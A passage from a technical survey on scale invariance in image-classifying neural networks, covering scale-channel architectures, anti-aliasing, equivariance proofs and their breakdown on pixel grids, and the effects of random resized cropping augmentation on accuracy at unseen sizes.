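
Graziani and colleagues also tested changes in resolution. They took 138 photographs in which the object filled nearly the whole frame and resized each to various widths between 75 and 500 pixels. The average probability that InceptionV3 assigned to the correct class stayed roughly constant between 175 and 300 pixels, a range that includes its training size of 299.

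A test with white noise showed that the network's features also depend on the size of the image itself. The noise contained no objects, yet a linear formula predicted the image's width almost perfectly from the averaged feature maps. The prediction failed when the averages left out positions affected by the padding that convolutional layers add at the border. The border makes up a larger share of a small map than of a large one, so the result of global average pooling can change with image size even when no object changes size.

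Invariance to scale is a disadvantage when size matters for a diagnosis, as the size of cell nuclei does in microscope images of breast tissue. Graziani and colleagues trained networks, pretrained on ImageNet, to predict the average area of the nuclei. Removing the layers of InceptionV3 after mixed8, where size information peaks, reduced the average error from 82 to 55 pixels. ResNet50 also improved when they removed its last layers. The predicted area can also be used to infer an image's magnification if the medical database does not record it.

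### How much do skip connections contribute?

*Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2025) examines whether skip connections combine a small and a large version of the same pattern. Each block of ResNet18 has a skip connection that adds the block's input to the output of its layers. For each feature map, Longon generated one image that produces a strong response at the block's input and another that produces a strong response at the layers' output, just before the two are added.

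A map passed the test if enlarging the first image by a factor of 2 increased the response of the block's layers, and if the responses to the two images after the addition were within a factor of 1.5 of each other. About 18 per cent of the maps passed in each of two intermediate blocks (23 maps in one and 46 in the other), but only eight passed in all the other examined blocks combined. The conditions are loose and the test used artificial images, so it doesn't show that the maps respond equally to real objects across a range of sizes.

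Longon then disabled the maps that had passed, replacing their values with averages, and measured accuracy on ImageNet photographs enlarged by factors from about 1.1 to 2. For comparison, he disabled the same number of randomly chosen maps from the same block. Relative to disabling random maps, disabling the selected ones reduced accuracy more on enlarged photographs than on the originals. The effect was small but appeared at every enlargement.

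This experiment removes feature maps and leaves the skip connections in place. A more direct test would be to train two networks that differ only in whether they have skip connections, which Longon leaves to future work. He also notes that earlier research found scale equivariance in InceptionV1, which has no skip connections, so a network can learn it without them.

Comparing existing families of networks does not isolate the effect of skip connections either. Kirupakaran's seven families did not differ significantly in tolerance after controlling for accuracy (p = 0.55). But all of them have skip connections or, in DenseNet's case, similar shortcuts that stack feature maps instead of adding them, so the comparison has no group without shortcuts. None of these experiments measures the separate effects of spatial pyramid pooling or feature pyramids.

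In theory, skip connections preserve equivariance if the layers they bypass already have it. Suppose that rescaling the image turns *x* into T(x) and *g*(x) into T(g(x)), where T resizes a feature map. Then the output of the block becomes

T(x) + T(g(x)) = T(x + g(x))

so the sum changes in the same known way. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026), in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, prove this for networks whose filters are combinations of smooth functions of adjustable width. They added skip connections to make these networks deeper and more accurate. With ordinary filters, *g* is generally not equivariant to scale, and adding *x* does not make it so.

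### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, showed how to add the blur that limits aliasing to existing networks, including those that use max pooling. Max pooling with a stride of 2 consists of two steps: taking the maximum of each pair of neighbouring pixels, then discarding every second result. Zhang's example is the row

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

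which gives 0, 1, 0, 1 after pooling. If the row shifts by one pixel, pooling gives 1, 1, 1, 1. With a blur between the two steps, the results are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are more alike.

Zhang trained versions of ResNet50 with blurs of different widths and tested them on ImageNet-P, a collection of short clips in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame. The table gives the percentage of pairs of consecutive frames in which the top label changed, and the accuracy on unmodified photographs.

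| Width of blur | Label changes, scaling | Label changes, shifts | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | 11.3 | 4.9 | 76.2 |
| 2 pixels | 10.6 | 4.4 | 76.8 |
| 3 pixels | 9.9 | 4.0 | 76.8 |
| 5 pixels | 9.5 | 3.8 | 77.0 |

The widest blur reduced label changes by about 17 per cent for scaling and 22 per cent for shifts. A method designed for shifts therefore also helps with small size changes, but most of the instability remains. Accuracy also rose slightly, even though blurring removes detail.

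A result by Azulay and Weiss helps explain why the benefit extends to scaling. They generalize their sampling condition to images in which different regions move by different amounts. Global pooling still gives the same total if each feature and its receptive field lie within a region that moves as a whole, and the stride keeps enough samples to reconstruct the response. A very small enlargement is close to this case because the parts of an object move slightly apart but hardly change size. With a larger enlargement, the parts themselves grow, and blurring can't make a fixed filter match them.

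Skip connections can add to the aliasing. When a block of a residual network shrinks its feature maps, the skip connection must do the same, often with a 1 by 1 filter and a stride of 2. *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (2020) points out that such a filter cannot blur, because it reads only one position at a time. It therefore passes on one position in four and ignores the rest. The skip connection supplies fine detail, so this can make the output depend on exactly where that detail falls.

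Blurring before each stride does not remove the aliasing that nonlinear functions cause. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) describes a network that addresses aliasing from both strides and nonlinear functions, and is designed to keep its output unchanged when an image shifts by a fraction of a pixel. Like *Alias-Free ViT*, it is designed for shifts, so Zhang's figures remain the more direct evidence on scaling.

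## Can scale invariance be built in exactly?

Scale invariance can be exact for an ideal image with unlimited detail and no borders. The classifier runs one network on copies of the image at every possible size and keeps the highest score for each class, extending the two-branch line detector described earlier. A real program can only approximate this.

### The proof

Let *I* be an ideal image and Iₛ the same image rescaled around its centre by a factor *s*. Let φ be any network that gives an image a score for one class, and define a new score as

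Λ(I) = the maximum of φ(Iₛ) over all s > 0

Now rescale the image by *t* before scoring it. Rescaling by *t* and then by *s* amounts to rescaling by *st*, so

Λ(Iₜ) = the maximum of φ(Iₛₜ) over all s > 0

As *s* runs through all the positive numbers, so does *st*. Both maxima therefore cover the same set of scores, and Λ(Iₜ) = Λ(I).

The same argument can be made with a graph of φ(Iₛ) against log *s*. Because log(st) = log s + log t, rescaling the image by *t* shifts the curve sideways by log *t* without changing its height. For example, if a network responds most strongly to digits 20 millimetres tall, the curve for a 10-millimetre digit peaks at *s* = 2. Enlarging the digit to 12.5 millimetres moves the peak to *s* = 1.6 but leaves it just as high. The area under the curve doesn't change either, so a network can also average the scores, provided neighbouring copies differ by a constant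 ratio.

The argument holds for any φ, even a network with random weights. It proves that the scores don't change with size, but they may still be wrong.

Jansson and Lindeberg show that the proof also works for an infinite list of factors with a constant ratio γ between neighbors, such as …, ¼, ½, 1, 2, 4, …, if *t* is an integer power of γ. As with the two branches, the guarantee does not cover other values of *t*.

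The proof also assumes that the object and the copies grow around the same point, which suits a single centred object. For scenes with several objects, Jansson and Lindeberg give a version that takes the maximum at corresponding points of the copies. Its output at a given point stays the same when the image is rescaled around that point.

### Resizing the filters instead of the image

A network can also resize its filters instead of the image. Perzanowski and Lindeberg describe these as the two main routes to scale equivariance, and for ideal images they are equivalent. Enlarging a filter by *s* and dividing its weights by *s*² to compensate for its larger area gives the same responses as shrinking the image by *s* and applying the original filter, except that the feature map is *s* times as wide.

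On a pixel grid the match is usually inexact. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2014), in *Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Network*, looked for a transformed filter T(f) that satisfies

conv(S(I), T(f)) = S(conv(I, f))

for every image *I*, where S resizes an image or feature map and conv applies a filter. This condition often has no solution, because it imposes more equations than the filter has weights. They therefore required a match only for image patches as small as the filter itself, then measured the remaining error on 100 whole CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the difference between the two sides as a percentage of the right-hand side.

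| Origin of the filters | Image doubled, same filter | Image doubled, transformed filter | Image halved, same filter | Image halved, transformed filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 11.6 | 1.7 | 14.1 | 1.6 |
| Ordinary trained network | 59.6 | 9.2 | 85.1 | 15.9 |
| Xu and colleagues' network | 66.1 | 10.9 | 107.2 | 17.1 |

Transforming the filter removes most of the error, but the error is at least five times as large for trained filters as for random ones. Xu and colleagues expected this difference because training adapts filters to a particular size.

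Later designs avoid interpolating the learned weights. *Scale-Equivariant Steerable Networks* (Sosnovik, Szmaja and Smeulders, 2019) builds each filter as a weighted sum of fixed functions, for example polynomials multiplied by a bell-shaped Gaussian curve. It enlarges a filter by computing the same functions at a larger size and keeping the learned weights. The formulas are exact at every size, but sampling them at pixel positions still introduces an error. A successor, DISCO, chooses the functions numerically to minimise the error on the pixel grid.

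Lindeberg's Gaussian derivative networks combine derivatives of a Gaussian of width σ. Enlarging an image by a factor of *s* makes its brightness vary *s* times more slowly, so an *n*th derivative becomes sⁿ times smaller. Multiplying each *n*th derivative by σⁿ compensates, because the width that matches the enlarged image is *s* times larger. Responses at corresponding points and widths are then equal. Jansson and Lindeberg show that a network applied to rescaled copies of an image gets the same normalization automatically if it learns such filters.

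### Where to combine the sizes

Xu and colleagues' network has columns with filters of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 pixels, plus mirrored versions, all derived from one set of weights. The invariance proof doesn't apply because the network concatenates the columns' outputs before passing them to the classifier.

In the network of Kanazawa and colleagues, every layer resizes its input to several sizes, applies the same filter to each, scales the responses back to the original size and keeps the largest response at each position. The next layer can then combine a small circle and a large one that the same filter detected. But the output doesn't record which size produced each response, so later layers may be unable to detect whether the parts of an object are in proportion. On MNIST digits shrunk by random factors between 0.3 and 1, this design reduced the error rate from 3.48 to 3.13 per cent.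 The training and test digits covered the same range of sizes, so this result doesn't show how the network performs on sizes absent from training.

Worrall and Welling (2019), in *Deep Scale-spaces*, instead keep size as an extra dimension of the feature maps. Their network starts from a stack of increasingly blurred copies of the image, where *f*(k, z) is the value at position *z* in the copy blurred enough for a reduction by 2ᵏ. With a filter ψ, the output at level *k* is

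Σ ψ(ℓ, y) · f(ℓ + k, 2ᵏy + z), summed over ℓ and y

At each higher level, the filter's weights are twice as far apart, and the filter is applied to a blurrier copy of the image, which has no fine detail to miss between the weights. Halving the image's size shifts the responses by one level. On microscope images of lymph tissue, this raised the accuracy of tumour detection from 87.0 to 88.1 per cent.

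Jansson and Lindeberg's scale-channel networks stay closest to the proof. They run a complete network on each copy and combine only the final scores.

### Tests on digits of unseen sizes

Jansson and Lindeberg built MNIST Large Scale by rescaling MNIST digits by factors from ½ to 8, placing them in frames of 112 by 112 pixels, and smoothing and sharpening them to reduce interpolation artefacts. Size 1 is the original size, and digits larger than size 4 may extend beyond the frame. They trained each network on 50,000 digits, either all of one size (1, 2 or 4) or of mixed sizes from 1 to 4. They tested it on 10,000 other digits at sizes from ½ to 8, each about 1.19 times the previous one, and averaged the results of three training runs.

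The ordinary network has eight convolutional layers and about 90,000 parameters. The scale-channel networks have about 70,000 parameters and usually process 17 copies of the image at different scales. Three of them are "foveated", meaning they crop or pad every copy to the same number of pixels. Enlarged copies then show only the centre of the picture in detail, while shrunken copies show all of it coarsely. FovMax takes the maximum of the scores, FovAvg takes the average, and FovConc feeds all the scores into another fully connected layer. A fourth design, SWMax, slides its network across each entire copy and takes the maximum over all positions and copies.

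The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Test sizes | Trained at 1 | Trained at 2 | Trained at 4 | Trained at 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ½ to 1 | 88.3 | 27.9 | 11.5 | 88.2 |
| Ordinary | 1 to 4 | 50.8 | 79.9 | 54.4 | 99.1 |
| Ordinary | 4 to 8 | 11.9 | 26.1 | 82.6 | 74.0 |
| FovConc | ½ to 1 | 80.8 | 22.4 | 2.6 | 89.7 |
| FovConc | 1 to 4 | 48.6 | 78.2 | 50.2 | 99.3 |
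| FovConc | 4 to 8 | 4.6 | 22.7 | 82.4 | 89.5 |
| SWMax | ½ to 1 | 95.1 | 96.9 | 91.4 | 97.1 |
| SWMax | 1 to 4 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 98.8 |
| SWMax | 4 to 8 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 82.2 | 79.4 |
| FovMax | ½ to 1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| FovMax | 1 to 4 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| FovMax | 4 to 8 | 93.7 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 94.4 |
| FovAvg | ½ to 1 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| FovAvg | 1 to 4 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
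| FovAvg | 4 to 8 | 90.8 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 96.5 |

The ordinary network's accuracy falls sharply when a digit's size differs from that of the training digits by more than a factor of about 1.4. Training on mixed sizes helps only within the range of those sizes. FovMax and FovAvg recognise digits of sizes 1 to 4 almost equally well, whichever size they were trained on.

FovConc also processes rescaled copies with shared weights, but when trained on one size it does no better than the ordinary network. Its last layer has a separate set of weights for each copy, and training on a single size provides no information about how to set the weights for other sizes. At the most extreme sizes, its accuracy falls below the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

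SWMax falls between the two groups because its sliding window covers parts of enlarged digits. One loop of an 8, for example, can fill the window and look like a 0. If that false match scores higher than the complete digit in another copy, the maximum selects it.

Jansson and Lindeberg also recorded which copies contributed most to the winning score. In FovMax and FovAvg, the factor of those copies changed with the size of the digit, as the proof predicts.

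Photographs are harder for these networks. Jansson and Lindeberg trained networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and tested them on rescaled ones. FovMax and FovAvg were more than 70 per cent accurate at a factor of ½ and about 50 per cent accurate at a factor of 2, compared with about 40 and 30 per cent for an ordinary network. The scale channels help, but accuracy still depends strongly on size. CIFAR-10 pictures are small and tightly cropped, so shrinking them removes needed detail and enlarging them cuts off parts of the object.

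*Graded convolutional networks* (2026) achieves similar stability on digits in a different way, by assigning numerical grades to a network's features. The network, trained on digits of various sizes, was 95.6 to 95.7 per cent accurate on similar test digits, and its accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points when the digits were half or twice as large. At twice the size, accuracy was 95.5 per cent with the correct grades but 82.2 per cent when all the grades were equal.

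### A less favourable comparison

In *Just a Matter of Scale?*, Altstidl, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) tested nine networks on emojis, handwritten digits, traffic signs and objects in aerial photographs. Every object appeared at all 48 sizes from 17 to 64 pixels, in 64-by-64-pixel images. In three of the four tests, they trained each network on one third of the sizes (small, middle or large) and tested it on the others.

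No network was best on every kind of image, and none kept its accuracy when the sizes differed greatly from those in training. Accuracy fell more at small sizes than at large ones. When training covered all sizes, Sosnovik and colleagues' network and DISCO were the best on traffic signs and the worst on emojis. On digits of unseen sizes, their accuracy was steadier than that of most networks, while Kanazawa and colleagues' design did about as well as an ordinary network.

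Ensemble, one of the three steadiest networks on digits, processes copies of the image at 64, 32 and 16 pixels with shared weights and averages their features. Altstidl and colleagues designed the other two, PixelPool and SlicePool, which apply each filter at every size that fits into the image. One pass through the digit training set took more than 90 seconds with these two designs, compared with 4.5 for Ensemble and 1.2 for the ordinary network.

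These results don't directly contradict the MNIST Large Scale figures, because Altstidl and colleagues didn't test FovMax or FovAvg. Ensemble, the most similar model they tested, has only three copies, each half the size of the last, and Jansson and Lindeberg found that this spacing noticeably lowers accuracy. Ensemble was also trained on 50 examples of each digit, whereas FovMax and FovAvg were trained on thousands. Lost detail can't be the whole reason for Ensemble's decline on small digits, since FovMax still recognised 99 per cent of digits between sizes ½ and 1, some of them smaller than any in the newer test.

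Altstidl and colleagues also measured how far the feature maps of four networks departed from equivariance. The networks that departed less were generally more accurate on unseen sizes. But among copies of one network trained from different random starting weights, those that departed less were not generally more accurate. They conclude that equivariance may not be enough for good results on unseen sizes, or that these networks are less equivariant than their designers assumed.

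### How pixels break the proof

**Gaps between copies.** Even the label can change when the digit's size falls between copies. Suppose the correct class scores 10 when the digit in one copy is exactly the preferred size, but only 6 when the digit in the nearest copy is 9 per cent too large or too small. If a rival class always scores 8, the label switches back and forth between the two classes as the digit grows.

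In a network with 17 copies from ½ to 8, each scale factor is 1.19 times the one before. The test sizes in MNIST Large Scale are spaced by the same ratio, so when a network was trained on a single size, every test digit was a whole number of steps larger or smaller than the training digits. The best evidence about sizes in between comes from networks with fewer copies. Accuracy improved considerably when Jansson and Lindeberg reduced the ratio from 2 to 1.41, but hardly at all when they reduced it further to 1.19. With a ratio of 1.41, half of the test sizes fall midway between copies, so such sizes seem to reduce accuracy only slightly on these digits.

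Certification papers often consider factors from 0.98 to 1.02, a range much narrower than one step. Within that range, even a 17-copy network with no interpolation error and no limit on its range of scales would have a guarantee only at a factor of exactly 1.

**The ends of the range.** When an ideal image grows by one step, the list of scores loses an entry at one end and gains one at the other. The maximum stays the same only if the lost score was not the maximum and the new score does not exceed it. Jansson and Lindeberg recommend including some copies that are much larger and smaller than necessary, in the hope that training will teach the network to give them low scores, but the design does not guarantee this.

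Worrall and Welling measured this effect in networks with random weights and eight levels of blur. The average equivariance error stayed below 1 per cent until a filter's receptive field reached the last level, then rose steeply. The image border causes a similar problem. FovMax's accuracy falls to about 93 per cent for sizes 4 to 8, partly because the border cuts off some of the digits.

**Interpolation.** Scale factors fail to multiply exactly on a pixel grid even when both steps are enlargements. Take a row of zeros with a single 10 at its centre. Linear interpolation by a factor of 3 gives

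0, 3.3, 6.7, 10, 6.7, 3.3, 0

while enlarging by 1.5 and then by 2 gives

1.7, 3.3, 6.7, 10, 6.7, 3.3, 1.7

The first step of the proof therefore holds only approximately. Jansson and Lindeberg saw signs of this in FovMax, which selected the copy with a factor of 1 more often than its neighbours when the test digits were small. They suggest that this copy had an advantage because it is the only one without interpolation blur. FovAvg, which combines all the copies, showed much less of this bias.

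The second step of the proof fails if shrinking loses detail and so can't be undone, because *st* then no longer covers every possible size. Worrall and Welling build this restriction into their theory by considering only shrinking. These operations form a semigroup, which, unlike a group, need not contain an inverse for every operation.

If the program uses only copies with *s* ≤ 1 and the image shrinks by a factor *t* < 1, the available factors become those up to *t*. These are a subset of the original factors, so each class's maximum score over the copies can fall but not rise. The label can still change, because the correct class's score may fall more than another class's.

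### Exact equivariance on a pixel grid

In *Truly Scale-Equivariant Deep Nets with Fourier Layers*, Rahman and Yeh (2023) avoid these approximations by defining scaling differently, as a reduction in the number of pixels in the image. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover an object that grows within a frame of fixed size.

Any row of pixels is a sum of waves, numbered by how many times each wave repeats along the row. Ideal downsampling removes all waves above a certain number and keeps the rest. Suppose that each wave in a layer's output depends only on input waves with the same or a lower number:

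Y(k) depends only on X(−k), …, X(k)

The remaining output is then the same whether the high-frequency waves are removed before or after the layer, so the layer is exactly equivariant. Convolution meets the condition because it multiplies each wave by a number without mixing it with others.

The usual nonlinear step, which replaces negative values with zero, gives different results depending on whether it comes before or after downsampling. Applied first to the row 1, −1, 1, −1, it gives 1, 0, 1, 0, which downsamples to ½, ½. Downsampling the original row first gives 0, 0, which the nonlinear step leaves unchanged. Rahman and Yeh solve this by computing each frequency of the output separately. For each one, they remove all higher frequencies from the input, apply the nonlinear step, and keep only the frequency they need. To save time, they do this only for a chosen list of resolutions.

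On MNIST digits between 8 and 28 pixels wide, the trained network had an equivariance error of 0.00 and an accuracy of 98.9 per cent, compared with 97.4 per cent for an ordinary network. When Rahman and Yeh replaced ideal downsampling with the more common Gaussian blur, the equivariance error rose to 0.05. The error is a ratio of squared sizes, so 0.05 corresponds to a typical difference of roughly 22 per cent of the size of the feature map.

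Rahman and Yeh's features are exactly equivariant, but their classifier's label is deliberately not invariant. A classifier that gave the same label at every resolution could use only the information that survives in the smallest version of the image, which in the extreme case is a single pixel of average brightness. Their classifier makes a separate prediction for each resolution, and training penalises it when it does worse on a sharper image than on a coarser one.

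### From invariant scores to a proven label

Let ε be the most that any class score can change over a given range of scale factors. If the correct class scores more than 2ε above every other class, the label stays the same, because the correct score can fall, and any other score can rise, by at most ε.

The theorem gives ε = 0 for the ideal network, but in the implemented network ε depends on the learned weights, the interpolation rule, the borders and the spacing of the copies. Jansson and Lindeberg explain that more closely spaced copies give a better approximation, but don't calculate a bound on the error. The measured equivariance errors can't be used as ε either, because they are averages over sample images at selected factors, and a single image at an untested factor could exceed them.

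A proof about the label must therefore cover the finished program, including the code that resizes the image. For a network with 17 copies, this means tracking the effect of a size change through 17 resized images and 17 runs of the base network before the maximum is taken.

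## How much robustness does training on rescaled images buy?

Training on rescaled images makes a network considerably more accurate at the sizes that the training covers. It helps less reliably at other sizes and provides no guarantee at any size. The usual method is data augmentation, which randomly alters each training image every time the network processes it but leaves the label and the network's architecture unchanged.

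### How software rescales the training images

Random resized cropping cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph and resizes it to a fixed number of pixels. The version in PyTorch, a neural network library, picks a rectangle that covers 8 to 100 per cent of the photograph's area and has a width-to-height ratio between 3/4 and 4/3. *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (Chou, 2026) reports that this is still the standard way to crop training images.

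A square crop that covers a fraction *a* of a square photograph has sides √a times as long as the photograph's. Compared with resizing the whole photograph, it therefore enlarges the content by a factor of

1/√a

which is 1 for the whole photograph and 3.5 for the smallest crop. PyTorch makes every area equally likely, so half of the crops enlarge the content by less than 1.36, and about 18 per cent enlarge it by more than 2. None of them shrinks it.

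Chou found that TensorFlow's standard version picks the height of the crop uniformly, whereas PyTorch's picks the area uniformly, so small crops are more common in TensorFlow. If the smallest area is 5 per cent and all crops are square, about 36 per cent of crops enlarge the content by more than a factor of 2 in TensorFlow, compared with 21 per cent in PyTorch. Training runs with the same settings can therefore use different distributions of sizes in the two libraries.

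Scale jitter resizes the whole picture by a random factor and then cuts out a window of fixed size, so it can both shrink and enlarge objects. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026), a benchmark of image-loading software, includes a version with factors from 0.75 to 1.25. *FAVE* (2026) varies the size of a box around the object by factors from 0.9 to 1.1. But it does not resize crops of up to 224 pixels, so for them the jitter changes how much of the surroundings is in the crop, not the object's size.

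Multi-resolution training varies the number of pixels in the image. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026) trains a general-purpose, non-convolutional vision model on images whose widths are drawn from six values between 128 and 432 pixels and four between 512 and 1,152. *SelvaBox* (2025) combines both kinds of change to train detectors of tree crowns in aerial images. It takes crops of various sizes and resizes them to random widths between 1,024 and 1,777 pixels.

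### Penalties for disagreement

A consistency penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows when a network gives different answers for two altered copies of the same image. If the network assigns the probabilities p(y) to the classes for one copy and q(y) for the other, a common measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · ln(p(y)/q(y)), summed over all classes y

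which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are equal. Botev, Bauer and De (2022), in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, average this quantity over all ordered pairs of copies and add it to the ordinary loss:

total loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct class) + λ · average KL

They set λ to 1. Suppose there are two classes, and the classifier gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 for one copy and 0.6 for the other. The ordinary losses are 0.105 and 0.511, which average 0.308. The divergences in the two directions are 0.226 and 0.311, which average 0.269, so the total is 0.577. The classifier already labels both copies correctly, but the penalty still pushes their probabilities closer together.

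On ImageNet, a 101-layer residual network reached 78.2 per cent accuracy with one copy of each image per training step, 79.3 per cent with eight copies, and 80.1 per cent with eight copies and the penalty. The penalty also made the predictions for different copies more similar. The copies differed in position and left-right orientation as well as size, so these figures don't isolate the effect on robustness to rescaling.

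Other penalties compare the raw class scores or the internal features. *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (2020) measures invariance separately from worst-case accuracy, because an invariant network can still misclassify images.

### Why objects look larger in training than in testing

*Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) analysed a side effect of random resized cropping. At test time, the software normally resizes the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps the central 224 by 224 pixels instead of a random crop.

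Take a square photograph 500 pixels wide with a dog that is 100 pixels wide. In the test, the dog is 100 × 256/500 = 51 pixels wide. In training, a crop of the whole photograph makes it 100 × 224/500 = 45 pixels wide. The smallest crop, with 8 per cent of the area, has sides of 141 pixels and makes the dog 100 × 224/141 = 158 pixels wide, if the crop contains all of it. In general,

test size / training size = √a · 256/224

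which lies between 0.32 and 1.14. The average of √a over all areas from 0.08 to 1 is

(2/3) · (1 − 0.08^1.5)/(1 − 0.08) = 0.71

so the average ratio is 0.71 × 1.14 = 0.81, which Touvron and colleagues give as about 0.80. The dog looks larger in training whenever the crop covers less than 77 per cent of the photograph, which happens about three times in four.

They corrected for this by enlarging the test image by a factor of 1/0.80 = 1.25. They enlarged the central crop by the same factor, from 224 to 280 pixels, so that it still showed the same part of the scene. Of the test sizes they tried, 288 pixels worked best for a ResNet-50 trained at 224, raising its accuracy from 77.0 to 78.4 per cent.

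A larger image also produces larger final feature maps, and the averages of these maps have a different distribution from those the last layer was trained on. Touvron and colleagues therefore trained a little further at the test size, updating only the last layer and the normalisation step before the final pooling. This raised the best accuracy to 79.0 per cent, at 384 pixels.

Later recipes include a simpler form of the correction. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) trains ResNet50 on crops of 176 pixels and tests it on crops of 224. The smaller training crop added 0.16 points of accuracy, and reducing the test image from 256 to 232 pixels before the central crop added another 0.22. Accuracy rose from 76.1 to 80.9 per cent in total, mostly because of longer training and other changes.

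With the default range of crop areas, the average size ratio in this recipe is 0.71 × 232/176 = 0.93. Objects therefore still look slightly larger in training, and PyTorch reports that the network still does better on larger test images. Keeping the 256-pixel test image would have given a closer match, with a ratio of 1.03, so the gain from 232 pixels probably comes from showing more of the photograph rather than from matching the sizes better.

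In *Input Resolution Downsizing as a Compression Technique for Vision Deep Learning Systems*, Morlier, Léonardon and Gripon (2025) used the same recipe for their baseline and again found that accuracy peaked at a test size larger than the training size.

### Gains inside and outside the trained range

Touvron and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on crops of a fixed size, which vary an object's position but not its magnification. Comparing these networks with those trained on random resized crops shows where varying the magnification helps. In the table, relative size is an object's size in the test image divided by its size in a training crop of the whole photograph, assuming the usual resizing before the central crop. Random resized cropping covers relative sizes from 1 to 3.5. The last two columns give accuracy in per cent.

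| Training image | Test image | Relative size | Fixed-size crops | Random resized crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 64 pixels | 0.33 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| 128 | 64 | 0.57 | 48.7 | 48.3 |
| 128 | 128 | 1.14 | 70.8 | 73.3 |
| 128 | 224 | 2.0 | 69.8 | 75.7 |
| 128 | 384 | 3.4 | 44.8 | 69.6 |
| 64 | 224 | 4.0 | 21.7 | 55.3 |
| 64 | 384 | 6.9 | 4.3 | 23.8 |

Within the covered range, the benefit grows from 2.5 points near the bottom to 24.8 near the top. It continues above the range, though accuracy falls steeply there. There is almost no benefit below the range. The loss of detail in tiny test images can't explain why augmentation helps so much more above the range than below it, because both networks in each row received the same images. Random resized cropping prepares a network for a camera that moves closer to an object, but hardly at all for one that moves away.

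The comparison changes the number of pixels along with the size of the object, so it doesn't test content scaling alone. MNIST Large Scale avoids this problem. On that dataset, training on mixed sizes helped the ordinary network only at sizes within the training range.

A network that never sees smaller objects in training can fail completely on them. *S2P-Net* (2026) reports that a convolutional network trained on four classes of object, with rotated copies but no rescaled ones, was 99.8 per cent accurate at the original size and 20.8 per cent accurate at a scale factor of 0.6. Guessing among four equally common classes would give 25 per cent.

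The benefit of multi-resolution training also depends on which resolutions it includes. *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators* (2025) studied networks that solve physics equations on grids. Training on two grid resolutions generally improved results at those two but gave no consistent gain at two others, while training on all four helped at all four. This matches the pattern in the ResNet-50 comparison, although image classifiers may behave differently from these networks. The evidence from *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* is more favourable. Its model remained robust at resolutions higher than those it was trained on, although the task was labelling every pixel, not classifying whole images.

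*Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) found that training one convolutional network at several resolutions in parallel tends to raise accuracy at high resolutions and lower it at the lowest. Reducing the mismatch between object sizes in training and testing weakened both effects.

Perzanowski and Lindeberg doubt that augmentation can cover wide ranges of size effectively. They argue that ordinary networks interpolate between training examples but extrapolate very poorly. They also question whether a vision system should need to see a new object from every distance at which it must later recognise it. They prefer to build the effect of distance into the architecture.

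### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

There is strong evidence that training on rescaled images improves average accuracy. In Touvron and colleagues' comparison, random resized cropping raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary test images from 74.6 to 77.0 per cent, with training and testing both at 224 pixels. The crops vary an object's proportions as well as its size, so the change in size may not account for the whole gain.

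But covering more sizes can lower average accuracy if training is short. Chou trained 522 small vision transformers on ImageNet with various crop rules. After 30 passes through the training set, accuracy was 67.1 per cent when the smallest PyTorch crop had 2.5 per cent of the photograph's area (a magnification of 6.3) and 69.7 per cent when it had 25 per cent (a magnification of 2). After 300 passes, the 2.5 per cent minimum gave the higher accuracy, 79.8 per cent compared with 78.9. The smallest twentieth or so of the crops largely determined how strong the augmentation was.

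None of these experiments measured the worst size for each photograph, but the published averages set limits on it. Take the ResNet-50 trained at 128 pixels with random resized crops, and suppose a photograph counts as correct only if the network is right at all three test sizes of 128, 224 and 384 pixels. The share of such photographs can't exceed the lowest of the three accuracies, which is 69.6 per cent. Nor can it be lower than

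100 − 26.7 − 24.3 − 30.4 = 18.6 per cent

which is what remains if no photograph fails at more than one size. For the network trained on fixed-size crops, the limits are 0 and 44.8 per cent.

Augmentation probably improved the worst case here, since a photograph that is hard at one size is often hard at the others. But the two ranges overlap, so the averages don't prove it. The lower limit also falls quickly as the test includes more sizes. Adding 288 pixels, where accuracy is 73.8 per cent, reduces it to zero for the augmented network as well.

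Augmented networks can still be sensitive to tiny changes in resolution. Touvron and colleagues increased the size of a ResNet-50's test images one pixel at a time. Its average accuracy rose overall but dropped at each multiple of 32 pixels, where the final feature maps change size, with a large drop just after 256. Random resized cropping doesn't train a network for such changes, because it varies the size of the content but always outputs the same number of pixels.

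### How far to rely on augmentation

Augmentation adds little computation because the software has to resize the training photographs anyway. It works with any architecture, and it can include other realistic changes, such as different viewpoints and lighting, if the software can imitate them. It also trains the network on images that have gone through real interpolation and cropping code, whereas the theorems about scale-invariant designs hold for ideal images. Training on smaller images can also save time. Touvron and colleagues took 124 hours to train a ResNet-50 at 128 pixels and adjust it for testing at 224, compared with 134 hours to train one at 224, and the two were almost equally accurate.

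Stronger augmentation has drawbacks. A small crop can miss the object altogether. Chou cites earlier research in which strong augmentation made networks confuse classes that are similar or often appear together. *SelvaBox* also warns that extreme transformations may impair training.

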